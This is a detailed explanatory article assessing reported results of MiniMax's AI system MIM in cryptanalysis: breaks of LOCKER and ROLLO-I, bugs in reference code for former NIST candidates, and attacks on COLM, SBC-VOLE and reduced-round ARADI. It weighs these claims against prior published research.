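MiniMax says MIM recovered LOCKER's shared secret for all parameter sets in 2 seconds. Leiphone reports that the smallest set, LOCKER-I, took 1.15 seconds using 12 threads. The 2-second figure is therefore probably also for multiple threads, whereas MiniMax reports single-core times for the hash functions and ROLLO-I.

Fluri and colleagues traced earlier models' successful attacks on both LOCKER and LAKE to faulty code. MiniMax says MIM solved LOCKER's underlying decoding problem with the buffer bugs fixed. If so, and if the corrected program still matches LOCKER's specification, the result points to a weakness in the design.

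According to MiniMax's post, solving LOCKER's equations directly needs a working matrix of 42 petabytes, which MIM reduced to 58 megabytes, about 700 million times smaller. Leiphone reports that the number of columns fell from 572 million to 2,240, and attributes the saving to a symmetry in the scheme's structure and to removing unknowns that the solver does not need.

The large figures agree with each other, because a square table of bits with 572 million columns takes about 41 petabytes. A square table of bits with 2,240 columns would take less than a megabyte, so the 58 megabytes must also include something else, such as many extra rows, larger entries or other working data.

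The 42 petabytes is the size of the problem when set up in the ordinary way. Nobody had attempted that, so the figure is not a previous record. The reduction shows MIM's gain over a naive method, which may be larger than its gain over the best method a specialist would have tried.

Recovering a shared secret gives an attacker less than recovering a private key. The attacker can read whatever the two parties encrypted under that secret, but must repeat the attack for each exchange. Each LOCKER attack takes 2 seconds, so one computer could work through about 43,000 recorded exchanges a day.

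LOCKER's security claims no longer hold at any of its proposed sizes. If each of the larger parameter sets can be broken in about 2 seconds, they offer no useful protection either. Bardet and colleagues gave no estimate of the attack's complexity for LOCKER's original sizes, because ROLLO had already replaced the scheme. For its successor, ROLLO-II, they estimated 93, 111 and 159 bits at the three security strengths. MiniMax does not mention ROLLO-II in its post.

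### ROLLO-I

MiniMax says MIM recovered an equivalent secret key for ROLLO-I-128 from the public key in about 6 seconds on one core. An equivalent key may differ from the owner's, but it decrypts the same messages. This is the more damaging kind of break because a single run exposes every message encrypted to that public key, and the attacker can start without intercepting any of them.

The improvement over 2020 is very large, although the two results are hard to compare exactly because the 2^71 estimate is for decoding one ciphertext, whereas MIM recovered a key. Assuming generously that a modern core performs several hundred simple bit operations per cycle, 6 seconds comes to about 2^43 operations, a few hundred million times fewer than the estimate.

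Leiphone reports that the attack took 5.97 seconds and less than 2 megabytes of memory, and describes the target as the 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128. MiniMax's post gives no version, and the name covers two sets of sizes because the ROLLO team filed an updated submission in April 2020, after the algebraic attacks. The 2019 label is plausible, since the second-round submission dates from March of that year, but Leiphone is the only source for it. If it is correct, MIM broke sizes that ROLLO's designers had already told everyone to abandon.

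The reported time is for the 128-bit parameter set only. MiniMax's post doesn't report a practical attack on ROLLO-I-192 or ROLLO-I-256, though the original security claims for both have been false since 2020, by 105 bits in each case.

Leiphone also says that MIM developed a general method, tried it on 27 configurations and set academic records in 14 of them. In the other 13, MIM apparently did no better than existing methods. MiniMax's summary of the two schemes does not give these figures. Leiphone does not list the configurations, so readers cannot tell from the count which schemes are now unsafe. It also does not explain what counts as a record, which might be a completed key recovery or only a lower estimate of the computation needed for a size that is still far too large to break.

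LOCKER and ROLLO were meant to withstand quantum computers, but MIM needed only an ordinary computer to break them. The earlier algebraic attacks did not need a quantum computer either, and Bardet and colleagues point out that one offers no real speedup for solving the linear equations those attacks depend on.

### Why NIST dropped ROLLO

NIST dropped ROLLO and RQC, the two rank-metric schemes in the second round, when it named its third-round candidates in July 2020. In its report on the round, it cited the new algebraic attacks and concluded that the analysis of rank-metric schemes needed more time to mature. It also encouraged further research on them because they offer small keys and a different mathematical basis from other candidates.

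The larger sizes had come too late to change this. Bardet and colleagues proposed theirs in the same paper as the attack. They lengthened the codes and raised the rank of the error from 5, 6 and 7 to 7, 8 and 9 for the three strengths, so that an attacker on ROLLO-I would no longer have enough equations to solve the system directly. By their estimate, public keys grew by only about half. NIST made its decision three months after the team updated its submission, when hardly anyone had had time to attack the new version.

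The estimates for the suggested sizes are uncertain. For the 192-bit set, the best known attack had a complexity of 2^197, only five bits above the target. *Revisiting Algebraic Attacks on MinRank and on the Rank Decoding Problem* later showed that the 2020 analysis had overestimated how much one way of combining the equations helps the attacker. The low figures for ROLLO-I-256 and the suggested sizes depend on that combination, so this attack requires more work than the table indicates. The same paper also introduced new attacks that require less work for some sizes.

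### How far the result reaches

Neither MiniMax's post nor Leiphone reports a break of ROLLO-I at its revised sizes. The 2020 estimates don't show whether one is possible, because they predate MIM's method. That method beat the old estimate for ROLLO-I-128 by a wide margin, but the same number of bits can't just be subtracted from 180. The original set gave an attacker far more equations than necessary, and the designers chose the revised ones to remove that advantage. The most useful next step would be to run MiniMax's published code on the revised sizes, or to estimate how much computation it would need there.

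RQC is the closest surviving relative. *RQC revisited and more cryptanalysis for Rank-based Cryptography* explains that in both RQC and the low-rank parity-check schemes, the rank of the error must stay near the square root of the code's length, where algebraic attacks are very efficient. In 2020, Bardet and colleagues estimated the security of the three original RQC sizes at 77, 101 and 144 bits. However, MiniMax reports a flaw in RQC-128's implementation and does not say that MIM solved RQC's decoding problem.

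A result on ROLLO-I is weak evidence about the strength of rank-metric schemes with different designs. Some can use errors whose rank is close to the largest value at which the decoding problem still has a single answer, where the older combinatorial attacks work better than algebraic ones. Some signature schemes also avoid hiding a special code. One is Durandal, from 2019, which Bardet and colleagues describe as a promising approach because it uses random matrices.

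Rank decoding is also a special case of MinRank, the problem of finding a combination of given matrices that has unusually low rank. Several signature schemes built on systems of quadratic equations depend on MinRank, including the former NIST candidates Rainbow and GeMSS. A better solver for one kind of instance may not help much with the other, because rank-metric schemes produce many more matrices and a much lower target rank than the signature schemes do.

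The 2020 work, for example, took 46 bits off the best attack on ROLLO-I-128, but only 7 off the best attack on the middle version of Rainbow, from 215 to 208. Against the smallest version of Rainbow, the new method was slower than an existing attack.

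## Errors found in reference code

MIM also found mistakes in the reference code that designers had submitted with their schemes. MiniMax counts more than a dozen, all previously unreported, and names ten packages from the post-quantum and lightweight competitions. Fixing such a mistake does not change the scheme's security claim. In its post, MiniMax defines cryptanalysis as work on designs and classes coding errors as software vulnerability research. By that definition, the results for ten of the release's nineteen targets are not cryptanalysis.

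Telling a design flaw from a coding error requires comparing the program with the specification. Fluri and colleagues count a flaw as a coding bug only if the code contradicts an unambiguous specification, and they write that such bugs "break a codebase, not the primitive". MiniMax's post does not set out this comparison for each package. The flaw in the signature scheme DRS is almost certainly a coding bug, because it is a typing error that the specification is unlikely to contain. A wrong parameter in LEDAkem is harder to classify because the specification might contain the same wrong number.

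Faulty code also casts doubt on measurements made with it. A cipher program that skips rounds runs faster than the real cipher, and a program with the wrong parameters can give misleading key sizes and failure rates. NIST compared candidates partly on speed and size, but the errors may have had little effect on those comparisons, because the post-quantum teams also submitted optimised programs for speed tests, and MiniMax reports errors only in the reference versions.

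| Package | Furthest stage reached | Error reported | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | Post-quantum, round 1 | Mistyped operator in the signature check | Forgeries in 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |
| RQC-128 | Post-quantum, round 2 | Leak from random sampling | Plaintexts recovered in 0.41 seconds |
| LAC-128 | Post-quantum, round 2 | Fault in handling failed decryptions | Chosen-ciphertext security lost |
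| KCL | Post-quantum, round 1 | Shortened seed | Weaker security, no figure given |
| LEDAkem | Post-quantum, round 2 (as part of LEDAcrypt) | Wrong parameter values | Weaker security, no figure given |
| QC-MDPC KEM | Post-quantum, round 1 | Skipped rounds, corrupted sampling or out-of-bounds memory access | None given |
| ISAP | Lightweight, final | Same list | None given |
| ForkAE | Lightweight, round 2 | Same list | None given |
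| REMUS-N1 | Lightweight, round 1 | Same list | None given |
| Shamash | Lightweight, round 1 | Same list | None given |

MiniMax gives a single list of error types for the last five packages but does not say which types occurred in which package. It names no product that uses any of the ten packages.

### DRS

DRS is a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its signature-checking code used the wrong one of C's two "and" operators, which differ by one character. The error let MIM forge signatures for every parameter set using only the public key.

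The forger never learns the private key, so the signer can't solve the problem by changing keys. Anyone who checks signatures with the faulty program is at risk until they install a corrected version. They can then recheck the signatures they accepted earlier, and any forgery that relied on the mistake should fail.

Even with the program corrected, the first DRS parameter set would not have the 128-bit security its designers claimed. *Learning strikes again* (Yu and Ducas, 2018) showed that DRS signatures leak partial information about the private key. With enough genuine signatures, an attacker can use this information to carry out a standard lattice attack with much less computation. Yu and Ducas estimated the security of the first parameter set at below 80 bits, and possibly below 70. A billion computers, each running a billion steps a second, would complete 2^80 steps in two weeks.

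In response, the designers proposed a new way to generate the random part of the key, which they expected to stop the attack and all its variants (Sipasseuth, Plantard and Susilo, 2019, *Improving the Security of the DRS Scheme with Uniformly Chosen Random Noise*). *Learning Strikes Again* (Ducas and Yu, 2021) found that an attacker on the revised scheme might no longer recover parts of the key exactly but could probably still learn enough about it to reduce the computation the lattice attack needs.

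NIST dropped DRS after the first round. Its designers, Plantard, Sipasseuth and colleagues, offer both the original and the revised code on their project page, *DRS, Diagonal dominant Reduction for lattice-based Signature*, which lists its last update as December 2018. MiniMax describes the faulty program as the official first-round code and does not say whether the revised version contains the same mistake.

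### RQC-128 and LAC-128

Schemes like RQC mix fresh random values into every ciphertext, and those values must stay secret. MiniMax says the RQC-128 program leaks information through the way it samples them. If the 0.41 seconds is the time for one ciphertext, an attacker with a single computer could read about 200,000 recorded messages a day.

This kind of mistake has more lasting effects than the one in DRS. Correcting the program protects future messages, but anyone who recorded ciphertexts from the faulty version can still read them. Changing the recipient's private key would probably not help either, since the fault seems to be in the sender's half of the program.

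Correcting the program would not rescue RQC's original security claims, which the algebraic attacks of 2020 had already disproved along with ROLLO's.

LAC is a lattice-based KEM with unusually small keys and ciphertexts. When a ciphertext fails to decrypt properly, the recipient's program is supposed to produce a meaningless substitute key, so that an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts learns nothing from the response. MiniMax says that the LAC-128 program computes this substitute incorrectly and that this error destroys the scheme's chosen-ciphertext security.

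The practical severity of this mistake is unclear. MiniMax gives no running time for LAC-128 and does not report recovering a private key. In the benchmark's version of the chosen-ciphertext test, an attacker can win just by distinguishing between two possible messages, and may still be unable to read an unknown one. Someone who only eavesdrops gains nothing from the mistake, because the attack depends on the recipient's responses. Systems that generate a new key pair for every exchange would also be less exposed than those that keep one key for years.

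Cryptanalysts had also attacked LAC's design through decryption failures. A 2019 attack on the version claimed to have 256-bit security recovers about one key in 2^64, using 2^79 steps after 2^162 steps of preparation. The attack is far from practical. Fixing MIM's bug would not prevent it, because it exploits failures that occur even in a correct program.

NIST dropped LAC in July 2020, but LAC's encryption scheme won a first prize in the Chinese national competition run by the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research. It is therefore a more plausible candidate for reuse than most of the ten. However, MiniMax found the fault in the NIST package, and other versions of the program may not share it.

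### KCL and LEDAkem

A cryptographic program usually expands a short random value, called a seed, into all the other random values it needs. MiniMax says the KCL program cuts its seed short but does not say how many bits remain, so the effect could be anything from negligible to a complete loss of security. A seed cut from 256 bits to 128 would still be infeasible to guess, but a processor core testing a billion seeds a second could try every 32-bit seed in about four seconds.

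If the short seed affects key generation, users would have to replace their keys as well as the program, because keys the faulty version produced would stay weak. NIST dropped KCL after the first round.

The mistake in LEDAkem's reference code is in the named constants that set the scheme's sizes. A program with a wrong constant may run a weaker version of the scheme while appearing to work normally. MiniMax does not say how much security is lost.

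The design had a more serious problem. LEDAkem's team merged it with a sister scheme, LEDApkc, to form LEDAcrypt, which reached the second round. In 2020 Daniel Apon, Ray Perlner and Angela Robinson of NIST, with Paolo Santini, showed that some LEDAcrypt private keys are extremely weak. At the 256-bit level, about one key in 230 trillion is so weak that an attacker can find it in roughly 430,000 guesses. An attacker trying this on a huge number of keys would need about 2^66 guesses for each key recovered, far below the claimed 2^256.

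The weakest LEDAcrypt keys are too rare to attack in practice, at about one in hundreds of trillions, but the researchers also found a continuum of less weak keys. They traced the weakness to the design, in which the private key is a product of two sparse matrices. LEDAkem builds its keys the same way, so correcting its constants would leave the weakness in place. The designers removed this structure in a later version of LEDAcrypt, but NIST dropped the scheme in July 2020.

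### ISAP and the remaining packages

MiniMax lists three types of error for the last five packages. The corrupted sampling was most likely in QC-MDPC KEM, the only public-key scheme of the five. The other four are authenticated ciphers, which have little need to sample random values once they have a key. The skipped rounds must then have been in one or more of these ciphers. Any of the five could contain an out-of-bounds memory access, in which a program reads or writes outside the area reserved for its data. Such an access may crash the program, expose data or have no visible effect.

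MiniMax reports an error in ISAP's code but no attack on the scheme. If the program skips rounds, it runs a weaker cipher than the one specified, and the security claim for the specified cipher is unaffected. ISAP was one of ten finalists in the lightweight competition, and cryptographers still regard it as a sound design. It is designed to protect devices from attackers who measure power consumption during encryption.

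NIST chose another finalist, Ascon, in 2023. The two schemes share several designers, and some versions of ISAP use Ascon's core scrambling step, but an error in ISAP's reference code is not evidence of a flaw in Ascon.

ISAP is also the package most likely to have users outside research. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, includes a Java version, which MiniMax does not mention. Java checks the bounds of every array, so a Java program can't have quite the same memory errors as one in C, but a logic error could carry over if the programmer worked from the reference code.

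The other three ciphers attracted less attention. NIST dropped Shamash and REMUS after the first round and ForkAE after the second. Romulus, a closely related cipher by the same team as REMUS, reached the final, and MiniMax reports no error in the Romulus code.

### Why reviewers missed the errors

The post-quantum teams submitted their packages in late 2017 and the lightweight teams in 2019, so Leiphone's claim that cryptographers around the world had checked this code for more than ten years can't be right for these ten packages. Most of the packages also left their competition within three years, after which few people had a reason to read the code.

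Even during the competitions, reviewers concentrated on the specifications. They had more to gain from attacking a design, which can make a researcher's career, than from finding a typing error in a program, which usually leads only to a short message on a mailing list. For example, Yu and Ducas used expert knowledge of lattices to find a subtle statistical leak in DRS signatures within a year of the scheme's submission. Their attack did not depend on how the program checks signatures, so they had no particular reason to examine that part.

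Standard tests are also poor at catching these mistakes. Teams produced the test values they submitted to NIST, known as test vectors, by running their own code, so a program that skips a round or uses a wrong constant agrees perfectly with its own test vectors. Someone who wrote a correct program from the specification would see a mismatch, and might well conclude that the new program was wrong and change it to match. (Blender's word-size bugs are an exception.)

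Tests that use only valid inputs will miss some of the errors. The DRS program correctly accepts every genuine signature, but it also accepts forgeries. In LAC, the faulty code runs only after a decryption fails, which almost never happens with honest ciphertexts. To find these errors, a tester has to try altered signatures and ciphertexts and check that the program rejects them or handles them properly.

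Errors like these seem to be common. At least 20 of the 135 former candidates in Tier 2, or about one in seven, have faulty reference code: the ten packages in MiniMax's release and ten others whose coding bugs Fluri and colleagues reported in July. Some of MiniMax's finds may not be entirely new, because the July paper does not name the additional schemes that Claude Mythos 5 broke in its sixteen-hour runs.

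Fluri and colleagues deliberately left the faulty code in their benchmark. They argue that checking a repaired version of every scheme would take too much work, and that each repaired program would differ from the one the community had published and evaluated. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it keeps uncorrected versions in circulation.

Mistakes in actively maintained code are more likely to be fixed once someone finds them. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their company's AI auditing system found seven bugs in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. One was a rounding problem in a version of RSA that splits the key among several parties, and another completely defeated the access controls in an encryption scheme. The CIRCL project has fixed all seven. Chaliasos and Pham's company sells the auditing system,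 so it has an interest in publicising these bugs, but the fixes are public.

An abandoned competition entry may have no maintainer to fix errors in its code. Newer candidates are less likely to keep such errors for years, because researchers can now run this kind of search as soon as the code appears, as they did in China's NGCC competition.

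## Attacks on recent research designs: COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI

The second part of the release covers designs that are newer or better regarded than the old NIST candidates. MiniMax says MIM produced forgeries or recovered keys for "several peer-reviewed constructions". Coverage of the release names two of them, the authenticated-encryption scheme COLM and the signature scheme SBC-VOLE. MIM also recovered keys from a version of the block cipher ARADI with half the specified rounds.

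COLM and SBC-VOLE have security proofs, so a successful attack on either raises the question of whether the proof is wrong or doesn't cover the attack. ARADI has no proof, and its designers explained little about it, but nobody has broken the full cipher.

### What a security proof guarantees

Proofs in cryptography are nearly always conditional. The designers show that anyone who could break the scheme could, with little extra effort, also solve another problem, such as distinguishing AES from a random scrambling of blocks. If that problem is hard, the scheme is secure. The proof also needs a model, an exact list of what the attacker may see and request and what counts as a win.

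A scheme with a security proof can still be broken if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, in which case the proof is correct but no longer guarantees security. The proof may also contain an error, as it did for the KEM KINDI. Or the attacker may use something that the proof's model leaves out, such as a device's error messages, or attack a version of the scheme that differs from the one in the theorem.

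The consequences depend on which of these has happened. If the underlying problem is easy, every scheme that relies on it is in danger. An error in a scheme's proof usually affects only that scheme and any others whose designers reused the argument. An extra rule for users may be enough to close a gap between the proof and the specification.

### COLM

A group of academic cryptographers ran the CAESAR competition from 2013 to 2019 to find better authenticated-encryption schemes. It attracted 57 entries and ended with a portfolio of six, two for each of three uses. COLM was the second choice for "defence in depth", behind Deoxys-II. A place in the portfolio is an expert recommendation, not a standard. *The COLM Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (2024), published in the *Journal of Cryptology*, describes the design in full.

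"Defence in depth" means that a scheme should keep some of its security when people misuse it. Most authenticated-encryption schemes need a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. Programmers sometimes repeat one by mistake, and in some widely used schemes a single repeat can let an attacker start forging messages. CAESAR's one critical requirement for this category was that forgery stay infeasible even when nonces repeat.

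COLM combines two earlier CAESAR entries, COPA and ELmD. It encrypts each message block twice with AES, and a mixing step between the two encryptions makes each block depend on those before it. This takes about twice as much AES computation as simpler schemes, but a processor can work on many blocks at once.

The designers' proof limits an attacker's chance of forging a message to at most about σ²/2^128, where σ is the total number of blocks the attacker has seen. This ignores a small constant factor and assumes that AES itself is not weak. The limit stops being useful when σ approaches 2^64, so the designers claim 64 bits of security. Many other schemes claim 128 bits, but 2^64 blocks is about 300 million terabytes, far more than anyone encrypts under one key.

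Faisal reports that MIM forged COLM messages after two encryption queries. In an encryption query, the attacker chooses a message and sees the key holder's encryption of it.

Under the proof, a forgery after two queries should almost never succeed. If each message is one kilobyte, the attacker has seen 128 blocks, and the chance of a forgery should be around 2^14/2^128, or 1 in 2^114. Longer messages don't explain the result either, because even two messages of about 69 gigabytes each would raise the limit only to about 1 in 2^62, and MiniMax describes the forgery as efficient. A weakness in AES is also unlikely to be the explanation, since one that showed up after two queries would endanger most encrypted traffic.

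So either the proof contains an error or it does not cover MIM's attack. It is impossible to tell which from Faisal's account, because he does not give the COLM version, the message length or the nonce rules. Some of the possible conditions would matter much more than others.

Repeated nonces would not excuse the failure, because COLM's main selling point is that it tolerates them.

Early release of decrypted text would better explain how MIM's attack could be consistent with COLM's security proof. A careful recipient checks the tag before using any of the message, but a device with little memory may pass on the text as it decrypts it. Researchers showed in 2017 that an attacker who sees this unverified text can forge COLM messages in practical time. If MIM needed the same access, its result would add little to the 2017 attack and would not contradict the proof. However, Faisal mentions only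 encryption queries, and an attacker who relies on unverified text has to send messages for decryption.

The attack could also depend on the version of COLM. The basic version has a single tag at the end, while COLM127 adds intermediate tags so that recipients can check long messages in pieces. A flaw in how COLM127 handles those extra tags might not affect the basic version. The specification may also not match the theorem, since awkward cases, such as an incomplete final block, are often handled more simply in proofs than in programs.

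Errors in published proofs can go undetected for years. OCB2, another authenticated-encryption scheme, had a proof from 2004 and became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge OCB2 messages after a single encryption query and traced the failure to a mistake in the proof. The closely related OCB1 and OCB3 did not share the flaw. If MIM's forgery works against standard COLM in the ordinary setting, it would also point to an error in a published proof, and cryptographers would need to check COPA and ELmD separately.

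It would also be more serious than the earlier forgeries against COLM, which were compatible with the designers' claim because they needed either unverified text or roughly 2^64 blocks of data. A forgery from two ordinary queries would refute that claim.

Cryptographers can settle most of this with MiniMax's published code by checking whether the target program reproduces COLM's official test values, then comparing the attacker's requests with those the proof allows. Until they do, COLM's protection against tampering is doubtful. There is less reason to doubt its confidentiality, because Faisal does not report that MIM could decrypt other people's messages or recover the AES key. However, real systems often need both properties to protect secrets, because an attacker who can get a device to accept altered messages may learn secrets from how it reacts.

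### SBC-VOLE

SBC-VOLE appeared at ASIACRYPT, one of the main annual cryptography conferences, in December 2025. SBC almost certainly stands for "subfield bilinear collision", a mathematical problem that Janik Huth and Antoine Joux introduced in 2024 as a basis for signatures. VOLE stands for vector oblivious linear evaluation, a technique for proving knowledge of a secret without revealing it.

In the SBC problem, the public key contains two lists, a and b, each with n numbers from a large finite field. The private key consists of two lists, x and y, each with n numbers from a much smaller field inside it. In the simplest case these are just bits. If a·x means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, the private key satisfies

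(a·x)(b·y) = (a·y)(b·x),

where neither x nor y is a multiple of the other. Dividing both sides by (b·x)(b·y) shows where the word "collision" comes from: x and y are two different lists that give the same ratio, (a·x)/(b·x) = (a·y)/(b·y). An attacker could compute this ratio for every possible list of n bits and look for a match. That takes about 2^n steps, so n must be around 128 or more to support a 128-bit claim.

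A signature is a proof, tied to one message, that the signer knows x and y. For each secret bit s, the signer chooses a random mask m. A verifier who holds a number Δ learns only m + sΔ, in which the mask hides s. The signer would have to guess Δ to lie about s afterwards. To make this exchange a signature, the signer first commits to all the masked values, and a hash function then determines Δ, so the verifier does not need to take part.

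SBC-VOLE's proof technique and the SBC problem it relies on can fail independently. FAEST, a candidate in the same NIST call as HAWK, also uses VOLE proofs but relies on AES instead of the SBC problem. A flaw in the general VOLE technique could affect both schemes, but a fast way to solve the SBC problem would not affect FAEST.

According to Faisal, MIM recovered keys from SBC-VOLE. He does not say which parameter sets it broke, how long the attack took, or whether the attacker needs any signatures. TechNode also lists practical attacks on signature schemes among the findings but does not name the schemes.

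Even so, the kind of attack gives some indication of where the fault lies. Faking the VOLE proof would naturally let an attacker forge signatures without learning the private key. To recover the key, the attacker must have either computed x and y from the public key or extracted them from information that signatures leak.

The public key seems the more likely source. The SBC problem dates only from 2024, and few people have had time to study it, whereas several other schemes use VOLE proofs and have attracted more attention. The problem could be easier at every size than its inventors thought, or the proposed parameters could be too small. Key generation could also be the weakness, because it has to build a public key that fits a known solution, and instances built this way may be easier than random ones.

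If MIM worked from the public key alone, it did not contradict the security proof. That proof would show that forging signatures is about as hard as solving the SBC problem, but the SBC problem itself is believed to be hard only because attempts to solve it have failed. COLM's underlying problem, by contrast, has had 25 years of scrutiny, so the proof or its scope is more suspect.

It also shows that peer review guarantees little about a new hard problem. Conference reviewers have a few months to decide whether a paper is correct and interesting. They can check a proof in that time, but they seldom attempt serious cryptanalysis of the assumption behind it. With a scheme less than a year old, MIM may have been among the first to make a serious attempt to break it.

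Whether the designers can repair SBC-VOLE depends on how the work required for the attack grows with n. If each extra bit still multiplies that work, larger parameters would restore security but make signatures longer. If the work grows slowly, no useful size would be safe. Running the attack on a range of sizes, given only the public key, would show which is the case.

### ARADI and its undisclosed design criteria

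An attacker with physical access to a computer can sometimes read encryption keys and other secrets from its memory chips. A processor can prevent this by encrypting everything it writes to memory, but it then has to wait for the cipher every time it reads something back. In 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published the specification *ARADI and LLAMA*, in which Greene, Motley and Weeks propose ARADI, a cipher that keeps this delay short. ARADI encrypts 128-bit blocks with a 256-bit key in 16 rounds.

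Greene and colleagues estimate that the fastest version of their ARADI hardware encrypts a block in 10.6 nanoseconds, while a commercial AES circuit takes 59. It needs 218,000 logic gates, compared with 125,000 for the AES circuit. A smaller version with 110,000 gates takes 17.9 nanoseconds. In *Software implementation of the NSA's ARADI block cipher on Arm Cortex–M4*, Rabelo and López found that ARADI can run nearly three times as fast as AES-256 on a small microcontroller, although the stream cipher ChaCha was faster still.

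Critics soon complained that the ARADI proposal gave no design rationale, concrete security claim or proof. *Differential-MITM Attack on 14-round ARADI* (Ghosh, Michel and Naya-Plasencia, 2025) contrasts it with most academic ciphers, whose designers publish the reasons for their choices. Without an explicit claim, the natural standard for a cipher with a 256-bit key is that no attack should be faster than trying all 2^256 keys.

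Greene and colleagues do explain some choices, mostly those that affect speed. They wanted each mixing step to be its own inverse so that the circuits for encryption and decryption would both be efficient. Each step uses three shift values, a, b and c, between 0 and 15, and is its own inverse exactly when 2a and b + c leave the same remainder after division by 16. All four published sets meet this condition. In one, the values are 11, 8 and 14, so 2a and b + c are both 22.

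That requirement still leaves 256 possible sets for each of the four steps. Greene and colleagues write that they chose theirs by "a limited search", but do not say what properties they were searching for. Outsiders cannot tell whether they tested for the weaknesses researchers later found, or knew of attacks that are not publicly known.

A design can be strong even if its criteria are secret. IBM and the NSA withheld the criteria for the substitution tables in DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s, and these later turned out to protect it against an attack that was not yet public. But when criteria are secret, outsiders have to rediscover any analysis the designers did, and they have one less reason to trust the number of rounds.

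LLAMA, the accompanying scheme that uses ARADI to encrypt and authenticate memory, had a more concrete problem. *Oracle-Based Multistep Strategy for Solving Polynomial Systems Over Finite Fields* (La Scala and Tiwari, 2025) reports that early critics found a flaw in how LLAMA handles starting values of varying length, which an attacker could exploit to undermine both secrecy and authentication. The designers acknowledged the flaw, and the specification now requires a fixed length for the lifetime of each key. Memory encryption would probably have used a fixed length anyway.

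### What earlier attacks on ARADI achieved

Leiphone reports that MIM recovered the full key of 8-round ARADI in as little as 2.4 seconds on a single core. It also says that researchers had previously broken at most five rounds. That is wrong if it covers all published attacks, because some reach 14 rounds.

Five rounds is a plausible record for practical attacks, although Leiphone does not say who set it. La Scala and Tiwari mention neural networks that can distinguish the output of up to five rounds from random data. Such a test, called a distinguisher, shows that the cipher is not behaving ideally but does not by itself reveal the key. *Byte-wise equal property of ARADI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-round distinguisher that needs 2^77 blocks of data, an improvement on earlier methods, and a seven-round distinguisher that needs 2^112.

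These amounts are impossible to collect in practice. Greene and colleagues expect users to change keys about once a day, and their fastest hardware encrypts about 890 million blocks a second. Running continuously, that hardware would encrypt about 2^46 blocks in a day and would need more than five million years to encrypt 2^77.

Attacks on more rounds are only theoretical. La Scala and Tiwari list a 10-round key recovery that takes 2^124 blocks and 2^177 steps, and an 11-round one that takes 2^126 blocks and 2^252 steps. The second needs a quarter of all possible 128-bit blocks and takes only 16 times fewer steps than trying every key. In *Improved Key-recovery Attacks on ARADI*, Dunkelman and Ghosh (2025) reached 12 rounds by exploiting the cipher's weak diffusion, meaning a change in one bit spreads too slowly to the rest of the block. The 12-round attack by Mandal and colleagues followed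 in October 2025, about a week after Ghosh and colleagues submitted their 14-round attack.

| Rounds (of 16) | Result | Practical? | First published | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Distinguisher | Yes | 2024 | La Scala and Tiwari |
| 6 and 7 | Distinguishers | No | 2024 | Kim and colleagues |
| 8 | Full key recovered | Yes | November 2026 | Leiphone (MIM's attack) |
| 10 | Key recovery | No | 2025 | La Scala and Tiwari |
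| 11 | Key recovery | No | 2024 | La Scala and Tiwari |
| 12 | Key recovery | No | July 2025 | Dunkelman and Ghosh |
| 14 | Key recovery | No | October 2025 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| 16 | Key recovery, slower than trying every key | No | June 2025 | La Scala and Tiwari |

La Scala and Tiwari call the attack in the last row full-round, but it requires the attacker to guess 251 of the 256 key bits and then spend about 35 seconds finding the other five. A computer could test all 32 combinations of those five bits in far less than a second, so the attack is slower than brute force and does not threaten ARADI. They estimate the total time at about 2^256 seconds and write that they "cannot claim that Aradi is broken". Their aim was to test a general method for solving equations and to learn about the cipher's structure.

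### What MIM added

MIM's 8-round attack is an advance, adding three rounds to the practical record if Leiphone's figure of five is right. MiniMax's broader statement that MIM extended "the highest number of attacked rounds" on a recent block cipher is true only of practical attacks, because the theoretical record remains 14 rounds.

Leiphone also says that MIM set theoretical records for 9 to 12 rounds. Since researchers had already attacked 10, 11 and 12 rounds, these can only be more efficient attacks on the same versions. That could still be useful progress, particularly for 11 rounds, where the earlier attack barely improved on trying every key. Leiphone doesn't report the resources MIM's attacks need, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

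Leiphone does not say how much data the 8-round attack needs either, but the running time of 2.4 seconds gives a rough limit, assuming it includes processing the data and not just a final stage of the attack. A core that performs a billion steps a second would complete 2.4 billion steps in that time. If every step used a new block, the attacker would need about 38 gigabytes of data, which the NSA's fastest hardware would encrypt in under three seconds. Changing keys once a day would therefore not protect an 8-round version.

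An attacker might still have trouble getting the right data, because many attacks on block ciphers require the attacker to choose the inputs. LLAMA mainly uses ARADI to encrypt a counter and then combines the result with the contents of memory, so someone who controls those contents does not directly control the cipher's input. An attack on reduced-round ARADI therefore does not automatically work against LLAMA with the same number of rounds.

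According to Leiphone, MIM found a mathematical regularity in ARADI's public parameters that nobody had noticed. That would fit earlier research, which found that the cipher mixes data slowly. La Scala and Tiwari describe another structural weakness that always lets one family of distinguishers extend to one more round without more data. Researchers tried changing the mixing steps and the order of operations in the substitution tables, but the weakness remained. They concluded that only redesigning those tables would remove it.

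### How to read a margin of two rounds

ARADI has 16 rounds and the best published attack reaches 14, which leaves a margin of two. This is thinner than the margins of AES, where Anthropic's attack covers 7 of 10 rounds, and ChaCha, which has 14 rounds beyond the best attack that Bernstein described. ARADI's margin is also shrinking, since the best attack went from 11 rounds to 14 in about a year.

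The number of unbroken rounds does not measure how much harder the attacker's job will become. MIM recovered the key for 8 rounds in seconds on one core, but its results for 9 are only theoretical, and apparently nobody can carry out that attack. An attack on 14 rounds may likewise be impossible to extend to 15 by the same method.

A small margin can also last a long time. Attacks on AES-128 reached seven rounds in 2000, and later work has only made those attacks more efficient. Cryptographers have studied ARADI for only two years, so it is too early to say whether attacks on it have reached a similar limit.

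No published attack on all 16 rounds of ARADI is faster than trying every key. A cryptographer told Leiphone that nobody could yet determine whether ARADI was completely broken, because its designers had not published their criteria. That seems mistaken, since whether an attack works does not depend on why the designers chose their parameters. The missing criteria do affect how much confidence to place in the remaining two rounds. If the designers had published an analysis predicting that attacks would stop at 14 rounds, the margin would look deliberate. Without one, outsiders cannot know whether the NSA expected these attacks.

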